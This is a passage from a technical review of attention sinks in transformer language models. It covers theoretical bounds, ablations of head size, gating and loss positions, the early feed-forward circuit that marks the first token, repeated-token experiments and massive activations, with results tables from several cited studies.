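The bound sums over more routes in a deeper model and on a longer input, and the weights in the sum are larger in a model with more heads. Barbero and colleagues therefore expect stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. But lowering this upper bound does not guarantee that the actual sensitivity falls. The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would change them too.

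Low sensitivity is not always good either. Lee describes how research on graph networks treats a small value of the same derivative as a sign of a problem called over-squashing, where a node has taken in so much information that a distant input no longer affects it. A sink that shields a token from a trivial change of wording could also shield it from a word that matters, unless the head switches to that word when needed.

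### Tests on trained models

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B with a paragraph about Shakespeare. They changed "greatest" to "best", which kept the token count the same, and compared the model's vectors for the two versions. With the BOS token in place, the change had a limited effect on other tokens. Without BOS, the change spread much further, and attention maps became smoother. They also asked the model to add up increasingly long lists of numbers. The token vectors in the final layer stayed further from their average when the prompt began with BOS, and the gap grew as the list got longer.

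These tests support the claim that sinks are useful, but they remove the sink by removing the BOS token, which may harm the model in other ways. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models with BOS always as the first token and then left it out, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of Gemma's extra sensitivity may likewise come from getting an input unlike those it was trained on.

Barbero and colleagues also tested the prediction about context length by training models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each. Models trained on contexts of 128 tokens had practically no sinks. Sinks became more common with longer contexts, until the rate levelled off. The models reached similar validation losses, which they see as a hint that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training capable models on long contexts.

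The test of the prediction about model size compared three Llama 3.1 models, using the first 64 tokens of 170 texts and a threshold of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.3.

| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Heads above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The trend fits the prediction, but depth, width and number of heads all grow together in this family, so the comparison cannot show which of them matters. Gu and colleagues saw no such trend outside the Pythia models.

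### Head size and short contexts

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) changes one design choice at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model trained on 100 billion tokens. The unmodified model had a sink rate of 46% and a perplexity of 10.1. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

Head size made a large difference when Sun and colleagues kept the total size of the attention block constant and divided it into either many small heads or a few large ones.

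| Head dimension | Number of heads | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 11% | 10.7 |
| 16 | 256 | 31% | 10.4 |
| 32 | 128 | 41% | 10.3 |
| 64 | 64 | 44% | 10.2 |
| 128 | 32 | 46% | 10.1 |
| 256 | 16 | 52% | 10.1 |

Sun and colleagues explain this geometrically. A head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from all the other keys, so that ordinary queries can score high on the sink's key and low on the others. Differences in head dimension cannot drive the trend in the Llama 3.1 family, because the heads of all three models have 128 dimensions.

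They also varied which positions counted towards the training loss. A range of 1 to 4,096 includes every position, and a range of 1,024 to 4,096 leaves out the early ones.

| Positions in the loss | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1% | 10.6 |
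| 2,048 to 6,144 | 6% | 10.0 |

Extending the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 hardly changed the sink rate, whereas leaving out the early positions reduced it sharply. This is hard to reconcile with the over-mixing argument. Predictions far into a text average over the most tokens, so a model that learns only from those should need sinks the most. The growth in sinks that Barbero and colleagues saw started from contexts of 128 tokens, in models almost sixty times smaller and with a twentieth of the training, so both sets of measurements may be right. But the prediction that longer contexts bring more sinks does not hold in general.

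Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly serve short-range prediction. Heads with a sink can see the whole text but attend mostly to tokens close to the query, because the first token takes the attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. The measurements are clearer than this explanation, which does not account for why a head at position 3,000 would no longer have distant tokens to ignore.

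Better-trained models also tend to have higher sink rates. When Sun and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.000075 to 0.0006, the sink rate rose from 19% to 52% and perplexity fell from 11.8 to 10.0. Doubling the training data brought the sink rate to 63% and perplexity down to 9.5. This correlation alone doesn't show whether sinks help prediction or are a by-product of successful training. A higher sink rate also doesn't always come with lower perplexity. A model whose learning rate stayed high until the end had a sink rate of 57% and a perplexity of 10.7, worse than the unmodified model.

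### What a softmax model cannot avoid

The necessity proof in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, by Yuval Ran-Milo, concerns one particular task. Each sequence starts with a BOS token, and one later token, at a random position, is a trigger. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger itself. At every other position it has to output the zero vector. The proof makes these assumptions:

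- Three coordinates of each input vector mark the token as BOS, trigger or ordinary. At least two further coordinates hold random content, drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density. The content of BOS is zero.
- The model consists of a single attention layer with one head, without feed-forward blocks, normalisation or residual connections.
- The loss is the largest error at any position in any possible sequence, so the model must do well in the worst case as well as on average.

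Under these assumptions, the attention on BOS at all non-trigger positions approaches 100% as the loss approaches zero. At the first position, BOS attends only to itself and the output must be zero, so the value vector of BOS must be close to zero. In a sequence with BOS and one ordinary token, the output at the second position must also be zero, so the ordinary token must have either a tiny weight or a tiny value vector. Adding more tokens to a softmax can only lower existing weights, so the argument extends to longer sequences.

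Suppose a head gives ordinary tokens a fixed share of its attention, say 10%, at non-trigger positions. It must then shrink the value vectors of many ordinary tokens to almost nothing, so at the trigger it can no longer recover the content it has to average. It can avoid this only by keeping the value vectors large and putting nearly all its attention on BOS at non-trigger positions.

The same argument covers any attention formula whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant and in which adding a token never raises another token's weight. The guarantee is much weaker for models with several attention layers. If the trigger is at the third position or later, some layer must have a sink at some non-trigger position, but the proof does not identify which layer. Ran-Milo also trained softmax models with several heads and with residual connections. In one with four layers and four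 heads, one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention, while other heads had clear sinks.

This is the best evidence that sinks are necessary under softmax, but it applies to only one kind of computation. The theorem gives no threshold for the loss below which a sink must appear. A real language model can tolerate a small unwanted output, and its feed-forward blocks and other heads can correct some of it. Like Guo and colleagues' toy task, this task doesn't explain why the constant token should come first.

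The low sink rates that Sun and colleagues got by training softmax models on late positions are consistent with the theorem, because a few sinks would be enough to satisfy it for several layers. Two of these models, with sink rates of 8% and 6%, had perplexities of 10.1 and 10.0. They show that a softmax model can predict text about as well with sinks in a small fraction of its heads as with sinks in nearly half.

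Ran-Milo concludes that penalising attention to BOS while keeping softmax may lead the model to rebuild the sink at another position or in another head, whereas giving heads a different way to output zero removes the reason for the sink.

### Gates and denominator biases

Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's vector. A gate near 0 makes the head's output close to zero, whatever its attention weights are. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained models with such gates on 3.5 trillion tokens and found no attention sink. They report that gating also improved performance, which they attribute to the sparse outputs and the extra nonlinearity.

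Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in their own model and varied what the gate could depend on.

| Gate depends on | Separate gate for each | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46% | 10.1 |
| Current vector | coordinate | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Current vector | head | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Current vector | token (shared by all heads) | 31% | 10.2 |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | coordinate | 42% | 10.1 |
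| Nothing (a learned constant) | head | 41% | 10.1 |
| Position | – | 41% | 10.1 |
| Token embedding | – | 31% | 10.0 |

Sinks almost disappear only when each head or coordinate has a gate that depends on the current vector, which contains information from the preceding text. A constant gate can scale a head down permanently but cannot turn it off for one token and on for the next. Sun and colleagues infer that the sink is itself a form of input-dependent gating, which the model stops using once it has an explicit gate.

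Other designs keep the softmax and add a term to its denominator. Softmax-1, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023 under the name off-by-one attention, adds 1. According to *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models replace the 1 with a learned term e^b:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The term acts as a sink with a score of b and a value of zero. Its score is the same for every query, whereas the score of Gu and colleagues' key bias depends on the query. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller's proposal and Xiao and colleagues' work on sinks. *Affine-Scaled Attention* mentions reports that the learned term made training more stable, but notes that it gives limited control over the resulting weights.

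The gated models are strong evidence that a good language model doesn't need sinks. They do not refute the idea behind over-mixing, because a closed gate stops a head from mixing tokens just as a sink does. A deep network may well need a way to keep many heads inactive, and sinks would then be how a standard softmax model does this without extra components.

### Does an early sink help training?

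Peng and colleagues disagree with the view that sinks are dispensable. They argue that a sink on the first token stabilises training and that models benefit from forming it early. To test this, they trained models with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, using two methods that promote the sink without adding parameters:

- Force-sink masking reserves 16 of the 2,048 coordinates of the residual stream for the first position. The model sets these coordinates to zero at all other positions and sets all other coordinates to zero at the first.
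- The other method, TNLM loss, leaves the prediction at the BOS token out of the training loss. That prediction is always the same guess at how a text begins, and Peng and colleagues argue that learning it interferes with forming the sink.

They compared both methods with a standard transformer and with gated attention, enlarging the feed-forward blocks of the other models to match the parameters that gates add. The table shows the average score on five multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and science, in percentage points relative to the standard model, at three learning rates.

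| Model | Sink rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 54% / 68% / 33% | 52.26 / 53.38 / 54.03 |
| Gated attention | 0.5% / 0.8% / 1% | +2.29 / +1.98 / +1.94 |
| Force-sink masking | 71% / 75% / 76% | +2.34 / +1.98 / +1.91 |
| TNLM loss | 51% / 55% / 57% | +1.67 / +0.55 / +1.40 |

Peng and colleagues' results do not support their claim that a higher sink rate consistently goes with better performance. Gated attention had almost no sinks but improved scores as much as force-sink masking did. The standard model scored best at the learning rate where it had the fewest sinks. At the two lower learning rates, TNLM loss raised scores while reducing the sink rate. In a separate comparison at 20 billion tokens, a model trained with BOS had a sink rate of 36% and averaged 53.5 on the same benchmarks, while one trained without it had a sink rate of 10% and averaged 53.8.

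The gains also mostly vanished with more training. After 100 billion tokens, the standard model had a sink rate of 86% and the gated model 2%. At the last three checkpoints, the gated model's average differed from the standard model's by −0.25, +0.19 and −0.01 points, and the differences for all the variants lay between −1.00 and +0.33. The standard model's average moved by almost half a point between checkpoints, and each configuration had only one random seed, so most of these differences are too small to interpret. Peng and colleagues still describe their methods as consistently better than the standard model at this scale, which the averages do not support.

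One benchmark, LAMBADA, is an exception. It tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from the wider context, and Peng and colleagues leave it out of their average. After 100 billion tokens, every variant beat the standard model on it at all three checkpoints, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The gains were 2.1 to 3.3 points both for the gated model, which has almost no sinks, and for the combination of TNLM loss with a 32-coordinate mask, which has sinks in 93% of its heads. The number of sinks therefore does not explain the improvement on LAMBADA.

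## How does a model recognise the first position?

Without an absolute position embedding, a "The" at the start of a text and another "The" at position 30 enter the first layer as the same vector, yet the model has to give them different keys and values. The feed-forward blocks, normalisation and residual connections apply the same calculation at every position, so they cannot create this difference. It has to come from attention, through the causal mask.

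### An output that is not an average

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1. Kiya and colleagues call this self-concentration. A head's output at that position is therefore the token's own value vector, whereas the output at position 30 is a weighted average of thirty value vectors.

A position i is in a value-non-mixing state if every token it attends to has the same value vector as i itself. Because the attention weights sum to one, the head's output is then exactly v_i, unchanged by averaging. Self-concentration, where a position attends only to itself, always leads to value-non-mixing. A text of identical tokens does too, even when the head spreads its attention over many positions, so the two conditions can be tested separately.

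Gu and colleagues point out that the first token's vector in every layer depends only on that token's embedding. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can therefore have at most 32,000 different vectors at the first position of a given layer.

Averaging leaves a trace of position even in an untrained model. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, froze the random weights of a transformer with no positional scheme and fed it sequences of 512 random vectors. They then trained a small classifier to predict each token's position from the transformer's output. The classifier did better than always guessing the middle position, and it did better still when the transformer had more layers.

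An untrained head has nearly equal scores for all tokens, so its output at position m is close to a plain average of m unrelated vectors. The variance of such an average shrinks in proportion to 1/m. For a model of width d whose weights start with standard deviation σ, Chi and colleagues derive a variance of

$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}$$

for each coordinate of the attention output. With their settings (d = 768, σ = 0.02), this is 0.094 at the first position, 0.047 at the second and 0.0015 at the 64th. The step from position 1 to position 2 halves the variance, while the step from 100 to 101 changes it by 1%, so this signal marks the start of a text much more clearly than any later place. BERT has no such signal, because without a causal mask every position averages over the whole input.

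Chi and colleagues trained a model without a positional scheme on web text. Its lowest layer still showed almost the same decline, but the higher layers deviated from it. The early layers matter most here because sinks appear within the first few layers of most models.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that attention in an untrained model with rotary embedding is also even on average. Random queries and keys have no preferred direction, so rotating them leaves the average attention at 1/i for a query at position i. Chowdhury also derives how much each input token influences the last one when attention is even. With four tokens and two layers of plain averaging, the first token contributes 52% of the last token's vector, the second 27%, the third 15% and the fourth 6%, because the early tokens also reach the end through the tokens between them. Chowdhury calls this the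 true origin of attention sinks, but the last token still gives each of the four an attention weight of 25%. When attention is spread evenly over 64 tokens, each weight is far below the usual threshold for a sink, so training has to turn the first token's greater influence into a sink.

### The length of an averaged vector

Peng and colleagues use a simple geometric model to estimate how much averaging shortens the output. They assume that every value vector has length 1 and that all of them lean towards a common direction u, as vectors in trained models do. Each value vector is then

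$$v_i = a\,u + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;s_i$$

where a is the cosine of the angle to the common direction and s_i is a random unit vector at right angles to u, different for each token. The dot product of a value vector with itself is 1. The expected dot product of two different ones is a², because only their common parts overlap.

If a head gives token i the weight p_i, the squared length of its output is the sum of p_i p_j (v_i · v_j) over all pairs. The pairs with i = j contribute Σp_i². The weights of the remaining pairs add up to 1 − Σp_i², and each pair contributes a² times its weight. The expected squared length is therefore

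$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c\rVert^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 + a^2\Big(1-\sum_i p_i^2\Big) = a^2 + (1-a^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first position has a single attention weight of 1, so the length is 1. With even attention over n tokens, Σp_i² is 1/n. For a = 0.5 and 16 tokens, the squared length is 0.25 + 0.75/16 = 0.297, so the length is about 0.55. As n grows, the length approaches 0.5 from above, because averaging does not shrink the common part.

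Peng and colleagues compared this with the first layer's attention output in three Llama models run without a BOS token. They count positions from 0, so their index 64 is position 65 here.

| Position | Formula (a = 0.5, even attention) | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.21 |
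| 5 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| 17 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| 65 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 1.05 |

The lengths fall and then level off in every model, as the formula predicts, but they fall more gradually. With a set to about 0.67 to match Llama-3.1-8B at positions 1 and 65, the formula gives 0.74 at position 2, where the measured length is 0.82. Uneven attention would explain this, since a head that puts most of its weight on one of two tokens does very little averaging.

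Length alone is also a poor way to detect the first token. The outputs at positions 1 and 2 differ in length by 6% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 1% in Llama-3.2-1B, and the first word varies between texts. Peng and colleagues describe this difference in length as the signal that the feed-forward blocks detect, but their geometric model contains a much stronger signal, the ratio between the token-specific part of the output and the part common to all tokens. Averaging leaves the common part at length a and shrinks only the token-specific part. With a = 0.5, the token-specific part has length 0.87 at the first position, which is 1.7 times the length of the common part. After even averaging over 16 tokens, it has length 0.22, which is 0.43 times the length of the common part.

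Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, ran an experiment on Llama-2-7B that separates these two signals. For the eleventh token of a text, they stretched the attention output away from the average value vector μ of the layer:

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o-\mu)$$

As λ increased, the token became a stronger sink. Multiplying the whole output by λ instead produced no sink. In the geometric model, the first operation enlarges only the token-specific part, so after even averaging over 16 tokens, λ = 4 restores exactly the proportions of an unmixed vector. The second lengthens the vector but leaves the proportions at 0.43. The network therefore reacts to how far an output departs from the average, and increasing its total length is not enough to create a sink.

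This also conflicts with Peng and colleagues' claim that mixing makes the direction of later outputs less consistent, while the first position keeps a steady direction. In their own model, the cosine between the output and the common direction is 0.5 at the first position and 0.92 after averaging over 16 tokens, so the later outputs are more consistent. The steady direction they measure at the first position of real models must come from a later step.

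### The two-block circuit

The feed-forward blocks perform that step. Peng and colleagues traced it in Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 texts of up to 64 tokens without BOS. They call the mechanism the P0-Sink Circuit ("P0" for position zero), which spans the first two layers.

In the first layer, attention produces an unmixed output at position 1 and mixed outputs elsewhere. The feed-forward block then takes the residual stream as input, which now contains the token embedding and the attention output. The first position is already distinguishable at this stage, although other signals partly hide it. When Peng and colleagues subtracted the output of one attention head (head 29, counting from zero), the first-position vectors formed a separate cluster inside the first feed-forward block. The subtraction is exact because the outputs of all heads add up in the stream.

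In the second layer, the feed-forward block greatly lengthens the first position's vector and turns it towards a nearly fixed direction. At each layer, Peng and colleagues compared each text's first-position vector with the mean of these vectors over all texts. The average cosine similarity was close to 1 after two layers, although every text began with a different word. Most of the added length is in a few coordinates, whose very large values are called massive activations.

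Li and colleagues looked for the part of the feed-forward block that detects the first token in Llama-2-7B. Each neuron in the block computes two dot products with its normalised input, passes one through a smooth switch that is close to zero for clearly negative numbers, and multiplies the result by the other. It then adds this product, times a fixed output vector, to the residual stream. In the feed-forward block just before the sink appears, a few neurons have unusually long weight vectors. For one of them, number 7890, the first token opens the switch and produces a very large second factor. For later tokens, either the switch stays mostly closed or the second factor is negligible. The neuron's output vector is close to zero in most coordinates and large in a few, so a strong response mainly changes those few.

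A fixed direction is useful because the blocks of a pre-norm model receive only the direction of the residual stream. If the first token's vector points the same way for every text, each head needs to learn only one way to find the sink.

The vector's length still matters. The large vector outweighs what the early layers recorded about the word itself, so the first token carries little content. Its length also keeps its direction stable during training. Peng and colleagues show that a small sideways change to the stream alters the normalised vector by an amount inversely proportional to the stream's root mean square. A sideways change of 0.1 turns the vector by about 6 degrees when the root mean square is 1, but by less than a tenth of a degree when it is 100.

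The circuit also explains why removing BOS weakens the sink in Llama-3.1-8B only in the first two layers. Similarly, removing BOS from Llama-3.2-1B lowers its sink rate from 90% to 79% across all layers, but only from 92% to 91% excluding the first two.

A model has to learn this circuit, and it seems to do so faster with a BOS token. Peng and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with and without BOS. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was much lower without BOS, but after 100 billion it was higher, at 80% compared with 77% with BOS. They argue that without BOS, the prediction at the first position interferes with the sink for longer, because it depends on the first word and keeps pulling the vector towards that word's meaning. However, leaving this prediction out of the loss did not reliably strengthen the sink, which counts against their explanation.

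### Making another token behave like the first

If the unmixed output marks the first token, a token in the middle of a text should become a sink once it stops averaging over earlier tokens. Li and colleagues blocked the eleventh token in Llama-2-7B from attending to anything before it and left all later queries unchanged. The eleventh token became a new sink.

Kiya and colleagues did the same in five models. They took 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens without BOS and forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer. The rates use the 0.3 threshold.

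| Model | Position 16, unmodified | Position 16, forced | Position 1, unmodified | Position 1, with 16 forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84% | 93% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 51% | 82% | 73% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 47% | 73% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 15% | 3% | 2% |

The forced weight itself hardly affects these rates, because it adds a weight of 1 for only one of the 49 queries that can see position 16, which raises the average by about 0.02. The rest of the average comes from later tokens, whose attention Kiya and colleagues did not constrain. The forced token's vector in the residual stream also grew much longer, as the first token's does.

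The first token stays a sink, and the two positions share the attention. At a threshold of 0.5, the sink rate at position 1 in Llama-2-7B drops from 88% to 54% when position 16 competes with it, and the rate at position 16 is only 1%. Forcing position 8 or 32 instead also creates a sink in every model, with rates between 47% and 85% in all except Mistral.

Kiya and colleagues then restricted the change to some of the layers.

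| Model | All layers | Layers 1 to 3 | Layer 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 84% | 77% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 67% | 13% |
| Qwen2-7B | 51% | 47% | 0.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 47% | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 15% | 14% | 14% |

Three layers at the start reproduce at least 90% of the full effect, while three layers in the middle or near the end have no effect. This is consistent with a circuit that finishes early. One layer without mixing is enough in Pythia, but Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B need more, so the two-block circuit that Peng and colleagues describe for Llama-3.1-8B may take a different form in other models.

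Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's dependence on the BOS token to its attention window. Once the window has moved past the first token, the model can no longer attend to it, so they think the model never learns to build a sink from position alone and relies on the BOS embedding. But Gu and colleagues' small models still formed a first-token sink with windowed attention, so the window alone may not explain why Mistral differs from other models.

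In Mistral, the first token is in the same unmixed state as the forced token at position 16, yet only 2% to 3% of heads have a sink at the first position, against 15% at position 16. When Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the rotary angle of a later position, the share at the first position also reached 15%, so something about the starting position may work against a sink in this model. They do not identify the cause.

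### Sequences of one repeated token

Forcing a token to attend to itself changes both its attention weights and its output. Repeating one token throughout the input separates these effects, because the head can attend anywhere but its output still doesn't mix in different tokens. When Gu and colleagues did this with a randomly chosen token, the sink rate on the first token fell to 0% in Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, all of which keep a strong sink on random sequences of different tokens. Only GPT-2 XL, which has learned position embeddings, kept a strong sink.

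The proof is short. In a model without absolute position embeddings, identical tokens enter the first layer as identical vectors, so they have the same query, key and value. At position t a head outputs

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} A_{ti}\,v_i = v\sum_{i=1}^{t}A_{ti} = v$$

whatever the weights are, because they sum to one. The residual connection and the feed-forward block then turn equal inputs into equal outputs, so all tokens also enter the second layer as identical vectors. The same step applies to every further layer. Every token in the sequence therefore has exactly the vector that the first token has.

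This holds for NoPE, relative biases, ALiBi and rotary embedding alike, since none of them touches the values. What differs is the attention weights. In the NoPE case all scores have the same value s, and each weight is

$$A_{ti} = \frac{e^{s}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}e^{s}} = \frac{e^{s}}{t\,e^{s}} = \frac{1}{t}$$

so the 64th token gives the first token 1/64 of its attention. Gu and colleagues also work out the other schemes:

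- With a relative bias, the weights depend only on distance. In T5's version all tokens at least 128 places back get the same bias, so at position 200 the first token shares its weight equally with the next 71.
- ALiBi subtracts the most from the most distant token, so the first token gets the smallest weight of all.
- With rotary embedding, each score lies between −ξ and ξ, where ξ depends on the lengths of the query and key. The first token's weight is largest if it scores ξ and all others score −ξ, which gives an upper limit of e^{2ξ}/(e^{2ξ} + t − 1).

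The rotary limit shrinks to zero as the text grows, but sometimes slowly. With ξ = 2, it is 0.46 at 64 tokens and 0.05 at 1,000. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out a sink at the length Gu and colleagues tested, and the measured 0% is stronger evidence against one.

The sink disappears with these repeated tokens because the network treats each one as a first token, so attention spreads out among them. Gu and colleagues note that all the repeated tokens have massive activations, and Kiya and colleagues observed the same at all positions in Llama-3.2-3B. The state that normally marks the first position can therefore arise without self-concentration, as long as the values are identical.

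Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, repeated the test on models with different designs. The sink vanished in Llama 2, which uses rotary embedding, and in BLOOM, which uses ALiBi. It survived in GPT-2 and, more surprisingly, in gpt-oss, which also uses rotary embedding. Fu and colleagues trace this to the learned term e^b in gpt-oss's softmax denominator. The proof shows why this term matters, because it requires weights that sum to one. With the extra term, and equal scores s for simplicity, the output at position t is

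$$\frac{t\,e^{s}}{e^{b}+t\,e^{s}}\;v$$

If s equals b, the output is half of v at the first position, two thirds at the second and 64/65 at the 64th. Identical tokens therefore produce different outputs at different positions, so the model can again recognise the start of the sequence.

### One different token

Kiya and colleagues extended the test by putting a single different token into the repeated sequence. If that token is at position 2, only the first token is unmixed. If it is at position 3, the first two tokens are unmixed and all later tokens can mix. The sequences had 64 tokens and no BOS.

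| Sink rate at position 1 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens identical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Different token at 1 | 78% | 77% | 55% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Different token at 2 | 80% | 80% | 54% | 16% | 0% |
| Different token at 3 | 68% | 69% | 42% | 7% | 0% |

In the Llama models and Qwen, one different token is enough to bring the sink back. With the threshold raised to 0.5, Llama-2-7B still has a sink rate of 65% when the different token is at position 2, but the rate is 8% when it is at position 3. In the second case, the two identical, unmixed tokens at the start split the attention, so neither can easily take more than half.

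Pythia is a puzzling exception, because forcing a token to attend to itself works well in that model. The amount of mixing may explain this. If a head attended evenly, the output at position 64 would be 63 parts the repeated value and one part the different one, so it would be almost unmixed again. In Pythia, the different token and the one after it receive visibly less attention than the repeated tokens, as expected under this explanation. With the different token at position 1, Pythia's sink rate also falls with sequence length, from 62% at 16 tokens to 9% at 32 and 0.6% at 64, while Llama-2-7B's falls only from 89% to 78%.

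Kiya and colleagues suggest that similarity between the repeated and inserted value vectors might matter, but they did not test this. Their definition of value-non-mixing is all or nothing, and Pythia shows that a graded definition is needed, one that measures how far an output is from a single value vector.

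## How are sinks linked to massive activations?

A massive activation is a single coordinate of the residual stream that is hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, at one or a few tokens. In most language models these tokens are also the sinks. The early feed-forward blocks that mark the first position produce the large values there, and heads begin to attend to that position in the next layer. This order suggests that massive activations cause the sink, and in Llama models heads do seem to use them to locate it. But researchers have also trained some models with sinks but no massive activations, and others with massive activations but few or no sinks.

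### Size, place and effect

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of these activations. It defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

| Model | Largest magnitudes | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | first token; first full stop or newline |
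| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | first token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" |

For a short sentence, one layer of LLaMA2-7B outputs about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are massive. They always appear in the same two coordinates, and their values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. The massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

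Massive activations differ from the outliers that make quantization difficult, which are coordinates with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them contained a massive activation.

To test whether the values matter, they changed them once, in the layer where the values first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

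| Change | LLaMA2-7B: perplexity | LLaMA2-7B: accuracy | LLaMA2-13B: perplexity | LLaMA2-13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so a model without its massive activations can no longer do them. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. Replacing the massive ones with their average over other texts did no harm either, so they carry no information about the current text. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations work like bias terms, which are constants that a network adds to a calculation regardless of the input.

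### How an early layer produces them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations block by block. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 adds them to the residual stream. Later blocks change the same coordinates by amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller, so the activations persist. The feed-forward block of layer 31 then adds values of about the same size and opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations before the model makes its prediction. In Qwen3-8B, the massive activations appear in layer 7 and disappear in layers 35 and 36.

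When the smooth switch in a feed-forward neuron barely changes the number that passes through it, the neuron multiplies two linear functions of its input, so its output is quadratic. For the coordinates with massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the sum over all neurons in Llama 2 7B depends almost entirely on one direction s of the input h:

$$F_k(h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

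Here F_k is the block's output in coordinate k, λ_k is a large constant, d is the width of the stream and θ is the angle between h and s. The last step holds because RMSNorm, ignoring its learned gain, scales every vector to length √d. A token whose vector has a cosine of 0.5 with s gets an output 100 times larger than one with a cosine of 0.05. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same direction s, so they become large together, and the constants λ_k set the ratios between them.

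The first token reaches this direction because it attends only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token of the vocabulary at the first position in seven models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, and the rest were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. Tokens rarely developed massive activations at later positions. Full stops and newlines can reach the same direction later in a text, because many early heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

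The quadratic formula assumes that the switch leaves its input almost unchanged. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models by comparing the switch's input and output. The assumption held approximately only in Llama-2-7B, where the cosine similarity was 0.97. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it was only 0.23, because the switch shuts off much of the signal.

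Their own explanation does not need it. They consider the case where one input coordinate x becomes very large and the others stay fixed. Neurons whose switch closes then contribute nothing, and the output of the remaining neurons approaches x² times a fixed vector. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the decisive coordinate is number 894. In one example its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. A single neuron dominates the response to this coordinate, and that neuron's output vector is large in the few coordinates that become massive. For Llama-2-7B, the analysis identifies two neurons, including number 7890, which Li, Jiang and colleagues had already found through its unusually long weight vectors.

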